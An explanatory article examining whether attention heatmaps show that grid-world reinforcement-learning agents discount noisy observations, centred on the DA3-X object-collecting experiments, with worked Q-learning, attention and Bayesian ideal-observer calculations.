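# Attention heatmaps as evidence that reinforcement-learning agents discount noisy observations

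## Background: what a grid-world agent sees and what an attention map shows

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, occasionally receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more of it. Most agents today are neural networks, and nobody can tell why one took an action by reading its thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. Some of these networks contain attention layers, which give every part of the input a weight between zero and one before mixing the parts together. A researcher can lay these weights over the agent's view as a heatmap, bright where the weight is high and dark where it is low. If the heatmap is dark where noise has made the view unreliable, the agent may have learned to ignore that part. Whether the heatmap supports this conclusion depends on what an agent can learn from reward and on what an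 attention weight measures.

### Rewards, policies and Q-values

At each time step $t$ the agent's world has a state $s_t$, the full description of where everything is. The agent usually gets less than that, an observation $o_t$. It picks an action $a_t$, the world moves on to a new state, and a reward $r_t$ comes back. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy, $\pi$. Training looks for the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards, which Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, write as

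$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps in an episode, and $\gamma$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that makes a late reward worth less than an early one. (The usual name for $\gamma$ is the discount factor. It concerns time, and has nothing to do with discounting unreliable cells.)

Many agents learn a policy by learning Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts well afterwards, with each reward discounted by a factor of $\gamma$ for each step of delay. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and an object worth 1 point lies two steps to the right. The agent gets the point on its second step, so the reward is discounted once and the Q-value of moving right is 0.9. An agent with accurate Q-values doesn't need a separate policy, because it can always take the action with the highest Q-value.

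The agent has to estimate these values from experience. After each step, Q-learning compares the network's estimate with a target made of the reward that actually came and the best estimate for the next state. Sorokin, Seleznev and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network*, give the target and the correction as

$$Y_t=r_t+\gamma\max_{a}Q(s_{t+1},a),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\bigl(Y_t-Q(s_t,a_t)\bigr)\nabla_\theta Q(s_t,a_t)$$

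where $\theta$ stands for all the network's parameters and $\alpha$ for the size of the correction. If the outcome was worse than the estimate, every parameter moves a little in the direction that would have lowered the estimate. That includes the parameters of any attention layer, and it is the only way in which reward ever reaches them.

### A window on a grid

A grid world is a board of tiles on which an agent moves one tile at a time. The standard library for building them is Minigrid. *Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes boards whose tiles are either empty or hold an object such as a wall, a key or a goal. The agent has seven actions, and by default the reward stays at zero until the agent accomplishes its mission. The agent usually sees only part of the board. Farama Foundation's *Four Rooms*, the documentation page for one classic board, specifies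 an observation of 7 × 7 × 3 numbers, which encode the object type, colour and state of each of the 49 visible tiles.

Other designs centre the window on the agent. Bramlage and Cortese (2020), in *Attention or memory?*, trained an agent to run a maze while seeing two cells in every direction, a 5 × 5 square, with separate channels for walls, rewards and the agent itself. For agents that share a board and collect objects, the channels would be three matrices, one each for agents, objects and walls, with a 1 wherever the thing is present and a 0 elsewhere. A cell that holds only an object then reads (0, 1, 0) across the three matrices.

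This square window is the agent's local observation. Its cells form rings around the centre. A 5 × 5 window has 8 cells in the inner ring and 16 in the outer ring, so almost two thirds of what the agent receives comes from the outer ring.

### What noise does to a cell

In the formal definition of a grid world, an observation function maps each state to what the agent receives. Noise makes that function random. Real sensors misread, often more so at a distance, and experimenters add artificial noise to find out how an agent copes. *Task-Driven Discrete Representation Learning* (2025), for example, *Task-Driven Discrete Representation Learning* (2025)

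 adds Gaussian noise to the pixels of a 30 × 30 image of a 10 × 10 grid, so that the agent has to tell its own highlighted position from random shading. For a matrix of ones and zeros the natural counterpart is flip noise, which reverses each recorded entry with a fixed probability. Bramlage and Cortese did something different again. They added up to 128 extra features that had no bearing on the task, and found that an agent with several attention heads kept its performance steadier than the baselines did. Those features were irrelevant. A flipped cell may be highly relevant and still wrong, and that is the harder case for an agent to learn.

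Some arithmetic shows how quickly flips spoil a view. Say that each cell holds an object with probability 5%, and that noise flips each of the 16 outermost cells with probability 10%. On average 0.72 real objects will show up in that ring at each step, along with 1.52 false ones. Only 32% of the objects shown there exist. At a flip probability of 50% the ring carries no information whatever. (Above 50% it would become informative again, for an agent that had learned to read it backwards.)

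The agent gets no label for the noisy cells and can learn about the noise only from rewards that fail to come. For example, the object two steps to the right is worth 0.9 if it is real. If the board holds nothing else of value, the corrections pull the Q-value of walking towards it down to about 0.32 × 0.9, or 0.29. An agent that has learned this treats the ring as less reliable in the only sense that reward can teach, which is that a report from there moves its estimates less than the same report would if the ring were clean.

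The Q-value does not show where in the network the change happens. Training may lower the attention weights on the ring, or it may leave them alone and either shrink what the cells contribute after weighting or correct for the noise later in the network. There is good evidence that reward alone can strongly shape attention weights. When *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) tracked a small transformer (a network built from attention layers) through Q-learning on a path-finding task, the weight on the target node rose throughout and ended above 95%. But the task involved no noise, so this example only shows weight moving towards what matters for the task.

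### Attention, step by step

An attention layer works on a list of vectors, called tokens, one for each piece of input. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut photographs into patches and turned each patch into a vector with a learned matrix. A grid-world agent can do the same with its window of cells, treating each cell as a patch.

An attention layer by itself does not represent the order or position of its tokens, so the network adds a position embedding to each one, a learned vector specific to that place in the window. This matters for noisy views because a false object and a real one are both encoded as (0, 1, 0). The position embedding lets the network treat an observation at the edge of the window differently from the same observation next to the agent. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that these embeddings start out with no information about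 two-dimensional position, so the network has to learn which cells are neighbours, and presumably also which of them form a ring.

The other addition is a read-out token, an extra learned vector that corresponds to no cell. It gathers information from the cells, and its final state alone goes on to the part of the network that chooses the action. Dosovitskiy and colleagues call it the classification token. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes it as holding, heuristically, global information about the whole input. For a 5 × 5 window the list thus has 26 tokens:

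$$z=[\,x_{\text{read}};\;x_1E;\;x_2E;\;\dots;\;x_{25}E\,]+E_{\text{pos}}$$

where $x_i$ is the content of cell $i$, $E$ the learned matrix and $E_{\text{pos}}$ the table of position embeddings.

The layer now computes three kinds of vector from the tokens, each with a learned matrix of its own. The read-out token yields a query $q$. Each token yields a key $k_i$, which the layer matches against the query, and a value $v_i$, the material that it will mix in. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, set out the form that nearly everyone uses:

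$$\alpha_i=\frac{\exp\left(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_j\exp\left(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}\right)},\qquad \text{output}=\sum_i\alpha_i v_i$$

The dot product $q\cdot k_i$ is large when the query and key point the same way. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights $\alpha_i$ that sum to one. Dividing by the square root of $d_k$, the length of the vectors, keeps the scores moderate. If the components of $q$ and $k$ are independent with variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. Without this scaling, typical scores for vectors of length 64 would differ by about 8. Since $e^8$ is nearly 3,000, one token would take almost all the weight, and the softmax would hardly respond to small corrections in training.

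In a small invented example, the keys have four components, which stand for "object here", "wall here", "inner ring" and "outermost ring", and the query is (4, 1, 2, −2). This head therefore gives more weight to objects and less to the edge. For simplicity, the example has only four cells and leaves out the read-out token's own share of the weight.

| Cell | Key | $q\cdot k$ | Divided by $\sqrt{4}$ | Exponential | Weight |
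|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner ring, object | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.776 |
| Inner ring, empty | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.105 |
| Outermost ring, object | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.105 |
| Outermost ring, empty | (0, 0, 0, 1) | −2 | −1 | 0.37 | 0.014 |

If the value of a cell is 1 when it shows an object and 0 when it is empty, the output is 0.881, of which the outer object supplies 0.105. If the last component of the query were 2 instead of −2, the head would weight both rings equally, giving each object 0.44 and each empty cell 0.06. Setting that one learned number to −2 therefore cuts the outer object's weight to about a quarter without changing the cell's content. If an agent discounts a noisy ring through its attention weights, it would do so in roughly this way.

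In practice, an attention layer runs several such computations in parallel. Each is called a head and has its own matrices, and therefore its own attention weights. The layer joins the heads' outputs and passes them through one more matrix. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads, arguing that a single head would average away differences that separate heads can keep. In an agent playing the video game Pong, Bramlage and Cortese found one head that combined the vertical positions of player, opponent and ball, and another that followed the player's horizontal position over time. An agent therefore has one attention map for each head in each layer, and anyone who shows a single map has either selected one or averaged several.

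### How attention maps came into agents

A heatmap shows the read-out token's weights on the 25 cells as colours, each in its cell's place in the 5 × 5 square. If the read-out token spread its weight evenly over the cells, each would get 0.04. This is a useful baseline because a colour scale can make small differences look large.

Researchers favored attention early on partly because they wanted to see inside the agent. Sorokin and colleagues built it into an agent for Atari games in 2015. Their network divided the screen into a 7 × 7 grid of regions, weighted the 49 region vectors with a softmax and fed the sum to a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. They then projected the weights back onto the screen. In the submarine game Seaquest, the highlight sat mostly on the oxygen gauge and moved to the submarine as it surfaced, and the agent's best average score was 7,263,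 against 1,284 for the same kind of agent without attention or memory. In Breakout, they showed the highlight following the path of the ball, but the attention agent scored 11 and the plain one 241, so a map can look sensible even when the agent plays badly.

*Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent whose decision-making part received information from the screen only through the weighted sums of four attention heads. The queries came from the agent's memory instead of from the image. Across 57 Atari games, the agent reached a median of 407% of the human score, against 285% for the better of two baselines. Its attention maps, overlaid on the game frames, showed heads that tracked enemies, scanned the path ahead or stayed on a fixed spot to detect anything that crossed it. Mott and colleagues considered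 such maps more trustworthy than those from other methods, but acknowledged that the maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story of decision making".

Recent work uses larger inputs. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) studies driving agents in which 16 learned query vectors, similar to the read-out token, attend to 280 tokens for vehicles, road points, traffic lights and the planned route. *Discrete-WAM* (2026) averages a driving network's attention over layers, heads and queries, and finds that the sky consistently receives weight, as do lanes and cars. Other systems use attention directly to counter noise and clutter. *StarWM* (2026), for example, trains attention to route information in an agent's internal model of its world. *Learning to Focus* (2025) gives a reason for such additions: standard attention over an agent's past makes it hard to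 pick out the few moments that drive reward.

For the many agents that have no attention layer, researchers compute saliency maps after the fact, for instance by altering pixels and measuring how the output changes. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) complain that people typically draw such maps for a few frames of one fully trained agent and interpret them by eye, which makes it easy to invent explanations. The same complaint applies to heatmaps of attention weights. Some recent policies need no map because a person can read their rules directly. Zhang and colleagues had a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra read the source code of environments, including Minigrid, and write the policy as an ordinary program. These programs matched or beat conventional reinforcement learning across their benchmarks.

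### From a low weight to an ignored cell

The inference at issue is that an agent discounts noisy cells if its read-out token puts little weight on them. Researchers drew it in 2022 for agents that collected objects through a noisy view. It is easy to make, partly because the usual description of attention already includes it. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines attention methods as mechanisms that let agents focus on relevant parts of their observations "while ignoring less important information". Under that definition, a dark cell in the heatmap counts as ignored without any further check.

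Mott and colleagues partly tested whether the faint regions of an attention map affect performance. They reran trained agents on four games after setting to zero every weight below a tenth of the largest weight in its map, and performance did not degrade. So in those agents the faintest regions contributed little that mattered. But the result covers only very low weights. In the worked example the largest weight is 0.776, which puts the cut-off at 0.078. The empty outer cell falls below the cut-off, but the outer object, at 0.105, is above it, even though it would look almost black on a heatmap next to the inner one.

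The bigger gap in the inference concerns the cause of the low weight. Benabdelouahad and colleagues, who set aside the dispute over whether attention explains decisions, compared three driving agents with the same architecture and training data but different rewards. Tokens for the planned route drew 33.5% of the weight when the reward paid for progress along the route, and 16.4% when it also penalised closeness to other vehicles, among other things. With no reward for navigation the figure was 7.1%, though that comes from only three driving scenarios. Nobody had made the route any less reliable. (Nor is 7.1% as little as it sounds. The route has 10 of the 280 tokens, so an even spread would give it 3.6%.)

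Low attention to the outermost ring of a grid-world window may also have a cause other than noise. Objects there are farther away, so they are worth less even when the view is perfect (0.9 instead of 1 in the earlier example), and less still if another agent might reach them first. Training could therefore produce the −2 in the worked example's query without any noise. A heatmap of one agent at one noise level would look the same whether the low attention came from noise or from the objects' lower value.

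## The experiment with object-collecting agents and noisy views

In *Distributed Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Coordination against Noise* (2022), Yoshinari Motokawa and Toshiharu Sugawara of Waseda University trained agents to collect objects while seeing a partly corrupted view, and drew heatmaps of the agents' attention. Earlier work on noise in groups of agents often relied on a central component to reduce the noise. Motokawa and Sugawara thought independent agents were more plausible in real applications, so each of their agents had to cope with its own noisy view. They also trained agents without attention on the same task, whose scores are a useful check on the heatmaps.

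### The game and the noise

Six agents share a board of 25 × 25 cells with three rooms. Each agent gets 1 point for collecting an object and loses 1 for a collision. Each has its own network and learns from its own rewards. Motokawa and Sugawara ran ten trials, each with 5,000 training episodes.

They corrupted the local observation with flip noise in three ways:

- Pure-noise ring: the window is 9 × 9, and each entry in the outermost ring flips with probability 0.5. The other cells are clean.
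- Noisy edge: the window is 7 × 7, and entries in the outermost ring flip with probability 0.2.
- Graded noise: the window is 7 × 7, and the flip probability is 0.2 in the outermost ring, 0.1 in the middle ring and 0.05 in the inner ring.

The pure-noise ring adds 32 cells that carry no information, so an agent loses nothing by ignoring them completely. Graded noise is a much harder problem, since every ring is partly informative and partly wrong. If 5% of cells hold an object, as in the earlier example, the average view would contain the following:

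| Ring | Cells | Flip probability | Real objects shown | False objects shown | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outermost | 24 | 0.2 | 0.96 | 4.56 | 17% |
| Middle | 16 | 0.1 | 0.72 | 1.52 | 32% |
| Inner | 8 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 50% |

Even in the inner ring, half the objects shown don't exist. The agent still needs to use that ring because it provides the best information available.

### How DA3-X gets from the window to an action

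Motokawa and Sugawara call their network the distributed attentional actor architecture, or DA3-X, where X can be any reinforcement-learning method. DA3-DQN uses a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates one Q-value for each action. DA3-IQN uses an implicit quantile network (IQN), which estimates the distribution of future reward instead of only its average. The baselines are DQN and IQN without the attention part.

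The researchers developed DA3-X from their earlier MAT-DQN, a Q-network that contains a transformer. They used MAT-DQN for agents that patrol an area together, and drew heatmaps from its attention weights. These agents patrolled better than agents with an ordinary DQN, although each agent trained individually.

Motokawa and Sugawara set out the computation formally in a follow-up paper, *Interpretability for Conditional Coordinated Behavior in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023). It starts from the list of tokens described earlier, with the read-out token (which they call the saliency vector) at the front. In the 2022 experiment each patch is a single cell, so the 7 × 7 window gives 49 cell tokens and the 9 × 9 window gives 81. The encoder has one layer with four heads, and the read-out token's final state is used to compute the Q-values.

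With only one layer, the read-out token produces its query before it has received anything from the cells, so after training the query is the same in every scene. A cell's key depends only on what the cell holds and where it lies in the window, so each head can learn only one fixed score for each combination of content and position. With three matrices of ones and zeros, a cell can hold eight patterns, so each head has 8 × 49 = 392 scores for the 7 × 7 window. The scene determines which 49 of them apply, and the softmax turns those, together with the read-out token's own score, into weights.

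A network like this can easily turn down a whole ring, because the position embeddings tell it which cells belong there. What it cannot do is turn down one particular false object, which has exactly the same content and place as a real one would have. Any discounting through the weights has to work by place and by type of content. (Motokawa and Sugawara evidently came to think that position deserved separate study, since *eDA3-X* (2023), their enhanced version of the network, includes an analysis of positional attention.)

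*Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs* (Brothers, 2025) argues against fixed learned queries because they stay the same when the mix of useful and useless inputs changes. This objection has less force in the 2022 experiment, where the noise is always in the same ring or rings.

### Objects collected

The following table gives the number of objects that the DQN agents collected, rounded to one decimal.

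| View | DQN | DA3-DQN | Gain from DA3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 209.8 | 232.1 | 22.4 |
| Pure-noise ring | 208.0 | 230.4 | 22.4 |
| Graded noise | 41.9 | 81.0 | 39.1 |

DA3-DQN performed better than the other network each time. Graded noise hurt both networks badly, which makes sense if half the objects that appear right next to the agent are false. The pure-noise ring hardly hurt either.

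### What the heatmaps show

For the agent with the pure-noise ring, the attention weights in the outermost ring are about 0.000. Attention spread evenly over the 81 cells would give each cell a weight of 0.012. A weight that rounds to 0.000 is below 0.0005, so the whole ring can't have received much more than 1.6% of the attention.

It doesn't take extreme scores to produce such a map. Brothers derives limits on the weight that attention gives to useless inputs. If there are $N$ inputs, of which $k$ are useful, and every useful one scores at least $M$ higher than the useless ones, which all score the same, the limit for a useless input becomes

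$$w\le\frac{1}{k\,e^{M}+N-k}$$

With 49 useful cells out of 81, a margin of 3.7 is enough to bring every cell of the ring below 0.0005. A margin of this size is not unusual, since the scores in the earlier four-cell example ranged from −1 to 3.

Under graded noise, the attention weights average 0.006 per cell in the outermost ring, 0.018 in the middle ring and 0.066 in the inner ring. An even spread would give each cell about 0.020. The noisier the ring, the lower the weight, as we would expect if the agents had learned to respond to the noise.

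But Motokawa and Sugawara also printed a heatmap for an agent trained without noise, and its averages are nearly the same, at 0.006, 0.011 and 0.071 from the outermost ring inwards. The outermost average is, if anything, slightly higher for the agent trained with noise, because the individual cells in that ring of its heatmap average 0.007. With noise, 17% of the objects displayed in the outermost ring were real, against 50% in the inner ring. If the weights had followed reliability, the outermost ring's weight relative to the inner ring's would have dropped to about a third of its value without noise. Instead, the ratio rose from 0.085 to 0.091. The middle ring's weight relative to the inner ring's should also have fallen, but it rose.

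These are averages over a few printed maps, and the weights depend on what is in view, so the small differences should be treated with caution. Still, the graded heatmap gives almost no evidence that noise changed the weights. Distance alone could explain the profile, since in the noise-free 2023 follow-up DA3-DQN gave a weight of 0.238 to a nearby object and 0.076 to one farther away.

The heatmap for the pure-noise ring is stronger evidence. Its weights are lower than the 0.006 that the clean agent gave to its outermost ring, although the pure-noise ring is one cell farther out.

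A network can also learn to give less weight to unreliable inputs whose location varies. *Generalized Locomotion in Out-of-distribution Conditions with Robust Transformer* (2025) describes a walking robot that trained on clean maps of the terrain's height. At test time, the researchers shifted whole patches of the map in random directions. They suggest that attention let the robot neglect the abnormal patches and rely on its sense of its own body, and they show attention maps for normal and damaged terrain. Since the robot trained without noise, it could not have learned where the bad patches would be. If its attention did drop on them, it must have been responding to their content, perhaps in combination with the other inputs. This ability differs from discounting a ring that was always noisy in training.

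### Agents that wander

In a second experiment, Motokawa and Sugawara added a different kind of noise by having two agents wander about instead of helping to collect objects. In the other agents' heatmaps, cells with a wandering agent had weights of about 0.02 to 0.03, while cells with a cooperative agent had weights of 0.09 to 0.125, at least three times as high.

This result is interesting, but it concerns relevance rather than reliability. The observation shows a wandering agent's position correctly, but that agent matters less because it doesn't compete for objects as a good collector does. It still matters somewhat, since running into it carries a one-point penalty, and a weight of 0.02 to 0.03 doesn't mean it is ignored. In a 7 × 7 window, that weight would be an average cell's share or slightly more.

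The network can't tell wanderers from collectors by how they moved, because it has no memory. With one layer, it scores each cell by its content and position. So either the observation marks the two kinds of agent differently, or the difference in weight comes from where they stood or what else was in view. If wanderers are marked, the network only has to learn a lower score for that mark.

The 2023 follow-up reports a similar comparison with a smaller difference. Its agents use DA6-X, an extension that feeds extra information, such as the agent's own position on the board, into the read-out token, so the query can change from scene to scene. One such agent gave a weight of 0.128 to a neighbour in a region where the neighbour could take the object between them, and 0.106 in a region where the neighbour's task didn't allow it. The agent gave way in the first region and went for the object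 in the second. Motokawa and Sugawara interpret the lower weight as a sign that the agent had learned when coordination was worthwhile. The behaviour fits their interpretation, but a difference of 0.022 between two chosen scenes is weak evidence for it.

Agents trained with reward don't always learn to stop attending to useless things. Beylier and colleagues trained agents on a version of Pong with a second ball that earned nothing, and the agents kept attending to it and playing it. When the researchers put 20 trained agents per variant through 100 controlled trials, the agents interacted most with whichever ball had drawn the most attention. So the low weights on wandering agents were not guaranteed. The Pong study also compared attention with behaviour over many controlled trials, a comparison the 2022 heatmaps lack.

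### A plain network copes with the noisy ring too

Motokawa and Sugawara later wrote that the attention weights had verified DA3-X's ability "to selectively distinguish important segments of observation". The scores seem to support this, since agents with attention collect more objects in a noisy world, as one would expect if attention lets an agent ignore noise.

But the noise also barely affected plain DQN, which has no attention. It collected 209.77 objects without the noisy ring and 208.02 with it, a loss of less than 1%. DA3-DQN collected 22.36 more objects than plain DQN without the ring and 22.35 more with it, so its advantage doesn't come from being better at ignoring those 32 cells.

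This is less surprising than it sounds. Suppose that a single noisy entry $x$ feeds into an estimate with weight $w$. At a flip probability of 0.5, $x$ is a fair coin with variance 1/4 and no connection to the reward. Once the constant term has adjusted, the expected squared error is

$$\text{error}(w)=\text{error}(0)+\frac{w^2}{4}$$

so every bit of weight on the coin makes the estimate worse, and training pushes $w$ towards zero. (This is an ordinary weight between neurons, not an attention weight.) A deep network is more complicated, but it gets the same push. It needs no attention layer to learn that some inputs are worthless, provided that they are always the same ones.

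In *Automatic Noise Filtering with Dynamic Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Grooten, Sokar and colleagues (2023) trained four simulated bodies to move while padding the input with features of pure noise, up to 99% of the total. The standard algorithm SAC, with ordinary fully connected networks, failed to learn a decent policy for the humanoid body when 90% of the features were noise. On the three simpler bodies, its disadvantage became large from about 95%. In the 9 × 9 window, 32 of the 81 cells, or 40%, are useless. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but a plain network coping with 40% is consistent with those results.

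Grooten and colleagues then did much better, still without attention. Their method starts with only a fifth of the possible connections from the input to the first layer. Every 1,000 steps, it removes the weakest 5% of them and adds the same number at random. This tends to keep connections to useful features and prune connections to noise. With 98% noise, agents with this input layer still learned good policies for the three simpler bodies. A picture of their connections would show few going to the noise features, much as a heatmap shows a noisy ring as dark.

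Attention may still help against useless inputs in some settings, as it did with the irrelevant features that Bramlage and Cortese added. But the 2022 scores show no such benefit for the pure-noise ring.

These scores may not show whether an agent ignores the noisy ring entirely. The ring lies four cells from the agent, and there are usually nearer objects to collect. At a density of 5%, the 48 clean cells around the agent would all be empty only about 9% of the time. An agent that chased false objects in the ring only at those times would lose very little, since it would have no nearer object to pursue. The plain network may therefore ignore the ring entirely, or it may follow the ring only when the clean cells are empty. DA3-DQN's score is consistent with both possibilities too, but its near-zero weights make the first more likely.

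### The larger gain under graded noise

Attention looks most useful under graded noise. DA3-DQN collected 81.01 objects against 41.88 for plain DQN, almost twice as many. This gain of 39 objects is also much larger than the gain of 22 without noise, even though both networks collect far fewer objects when noise is added. This is good evidence that the DA3 architecture as a whole performs better than plain DQN when the view is unreliable but still informative.

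It is much weaker evidence that the attention weights are responsible. The clean and noisy heatmaps have nearly the same profile, so if DA3-DQN discounts the outer rings more under noise, much of the extra discounting probably happens outside the attention weights.

Gaps between methods also tend to widen as a task gets harder, whatever the methods are. *SIGMA* (2026) found that differences in win rate between ways of training cooperating agents grew as observations became noisier. Its own method combines attention between groups of agents with a consensus step inside each group, so its growing lead can't be credited to attention alone either.

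The 2023 follow-up shows the gap widening with no noise at all. Motokawa and Sugawara used a similar game with eight agents, 40 objects and a clean 7 × 7 window, and repeated each run three times. In some runs the agents also received their own position on the board, or that and the positions of all objects. This extra information was correct and potentially useful. The agents collected the following numbers of objects:

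| Extra input | DQN | DA3-DQN | IQN | DA3-IQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 360.22 | 402.43 | 398.85 | 410.41 |
| Own position | 305.59 | 410.95 | 323.51 | 419.39 |
| Own position and all objects | 73.50 | 446.11 | 342.13 | 455.87 |

In the top row, DA3 adds 42 objects to DQN but only 12 to IQN, so the size of the gain depends heavily on the learning method. The spread around these averages is about 30 objects, though, so the gain of 12 may not mean much. Further down, when the agents get all the extra information, plain DQN drops sharply to 73.50 objects while DA3-DQN collects 446.11, a far bigger gap than any in the noise experiment. Motokawa and Sugawara attribute the plain networks' poor results to "state complexity overload", meaning that the networks had trouble learning from a larger and more complicated input, even though all of it was true.

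Graded noise also makes the input more complicated. It fills the window with several false objects at once, and the network has to learn a different degree of trust for each ring. The gain of 39 objects could arise partly or wholly because DA3-DQN is easier to train on difficult inputs. In that case, the gain should not count as evidence about discounting.

How the networks condense their input may matter too. Brothers compared several ways of pooling, which means merging many vectors into one. Max pooling keeps the largest value of each feature, which is a problem with flip noise because a false object has as large a value as a real one. At a flip probability of 0.2, a block of four empty cells would show at least one object 59% of the time. But a read-out token doesn't reliably solve this. As the number of distractors rose in one of Brothers's tests, performance fell by 70.4% with a read-out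 token, by 60.7% with max pooling, and by 50.9% with a form of attention whose query comes from an input known to be useful. Because the read-out token did worst of the three, it is harder to attribute DA3-DQN's lead to its use of one.

Replacing only the attention in DA3-DQN and keeping everything else would test what attention contributes. *Learning to Contest* (2026) did this for agents that have to share resources fairly and resist a selfish newcomer. The researchers swapped the attention block for three other ways of combining the same information and trained every version identically. They scored each version against a fresh opponent trained to exploit it, where lower scores are better. Two kinds of simple pooling did worse than attention, which scored 1.37. A recurrent network, which reads the agents' tokens one after another, was competitive with attention overall and did better when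 there was little competition. Under the fiercest competition, attention was steadier, at 1.16 ± 0.20 against the recurrent network's 1.99 ± 1.50. The researchers concluded that the benefit came from adaptive aggregation of the agents' behaviour, "not attention per se".

DA3-DQN replaces the whole front of the plain DQN network, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of attention. A better baseline would have been a version of DA3-DQN with the same tokens and position embeddings, but with fixed equal weights in place of attention. If that version had also collected around 81 objects under graded noise, the attention weights could not have been the reason for the gain over plain DQN.

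## What counts as discounting, and how to design a test that can show it

Replacing DA3-DQN's attention with fixed equal weights would show whether attention helped the agent collect objects, but not whether the agent discounted the noisy cells, or discounted them enough. Judging that requires a standard, usually an ideal observer, which is an imaginary agent that knows how often each cell's observation is wrong and draws the best possible conclusion from what it sees.

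### How far to trust a displayed object

Assume again that 5% of cells hold an object. (Motokawa and Sugawara scattered 25 objects over a board of 625 cells, which makes 4%, but the objects appear only in part of the board and lie more densely there.) Before the agent looks at a cell, the odds that it holds an object are 1 to 19. If flip noise has probability $\varepsilon$, a cell with an object shows it with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and an empty cell shows a false one with probability $\varepsilon$. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the two:

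$$\frac{P(\text{object}\mid\text{shown})}{P(\text{empty}\mid\text{shown})}=\frac{0.05}{0.95}\times\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

At a flip probability of 0.05, the second ratio is 19, which cancels the prior odds, so a displayed object is real half the time. At 0.1, the ratio is 9 and the odds are 9 to 19, so the probability is 9/28, or 0.32. At 0.2, the odds are 4 to 19 and the probability is 4/23, or 0.17. At 0.5, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at the prior 5%.

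Noise can also hide an object, so a cell that looks empty may not be. The reading's effect on the observer's belief is the difference between the probability that the cell holds an object when one is shown and the probability that it does when none is shown. In a clean view, this difference is 1.

A second measure is the information per cell, in bits:

$$I=H\bigl(0.05(1-\varepsilon)+0.95\,\varepsilon\bigr)-H(\varepsilon),\qquad H(x)=-x\log_2 x-(1-x)\log_2(1-x)$$

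$H(x)$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, of a yes-or-no event with probability $x$. The first term is the total uncertainty of the reading, and the second is the part due to noise alone. At a flip probability of 0.2, a cell shows an object 23% of the time, so the information is $H(0.23)-H(0.2)=0.778-0.722=0.056$ bits.

| Flip probability | Object real if shown | Object present if not shown | Shift in belief | Bits per cell |
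|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.003 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.006 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.013 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The shift in belief determines how much an agent should discount a noisy reading. If a cell has a flip probability of 0.2, changing its reading should move the Q-values roughly a sixth as much as it would in a clean cell.

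The right amount of discounting also depends on what the cell shows, because rarer things warrant more distrust at the same noise level. Each agent shares the board with only five others, so the prior odds of finding one in a given cell are about 1 to 124. Even in the inner ring, where the flip probability is 0.05, a displayed agent is real only 13% of the time, compared with 50% for a displayed object.

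In the clean heatmap, cells with objects receive extra weight. Motokawa and Sugawara observed that under graded noise, cells showing objects or agents no longer did. This could be genuine discounting of displayed objects wherever they appear, which ring averages would not show. The observation is only a hint, because it rests on one printed scene.

### What memory changes

DA3-X has no memory, so the figures above are the right benchmark for it. An agent with memory can do better if the environment draws fresh noise at every step, because it can multiply together the odds from independent readings of the same cell.

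Suppose an agent under graded noise walks straight towards a displayed object, which appears first in the outermost ring, then in the middle ring and then in the inner ring. The three readings have likelihood ratios of 4, 9 and 19. An observer that remembers every reading believes the object is there with probability 0.17 after the first, 0.65 after the second and 0.97 after the third. For an observer that sees only the current reading, the probabilities are 0.17, 0.32 and 0.50. These figures ignore the chance that another agent takes the object in the meantime. Memory therefore makes even the outermost ring useful, because later readings can confirm the first. If the environment instead drew the noise once per episode and kept it, a second look at a cell would mostly repeat the first error.

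Such an observer's full record is a belief state, which assigns a probability to every state the world might be in. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (Rangarajan and Rao, 2026) uses a belief state for an agent in a noisy grid world and notes that the belief state accumulates information from all past observations.

Memory also lowers the weight that a new reading deserves. For numerical quantities, the standard rule is the Kalman filter, which Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, fit to the answers of language models that estimate lengths and distances:

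$$K_t=\frac{P_t}{P_t+r},\qquad \mu_t=\mu_{t-1}+K_t\,(x_t-\mu_{t-1})$$

Here $\mu$ is the estimate, $x_t$ the new reading, $r$ the variance of the noise and $P_t$ the variance of the estimate just before the reading. If $P$ starts out equal to $r$ and the true value never changes, the weight $K$ on each new reading goes 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The weight falls because the estimate's variance shrinks with each reading, while the noise stays the same.

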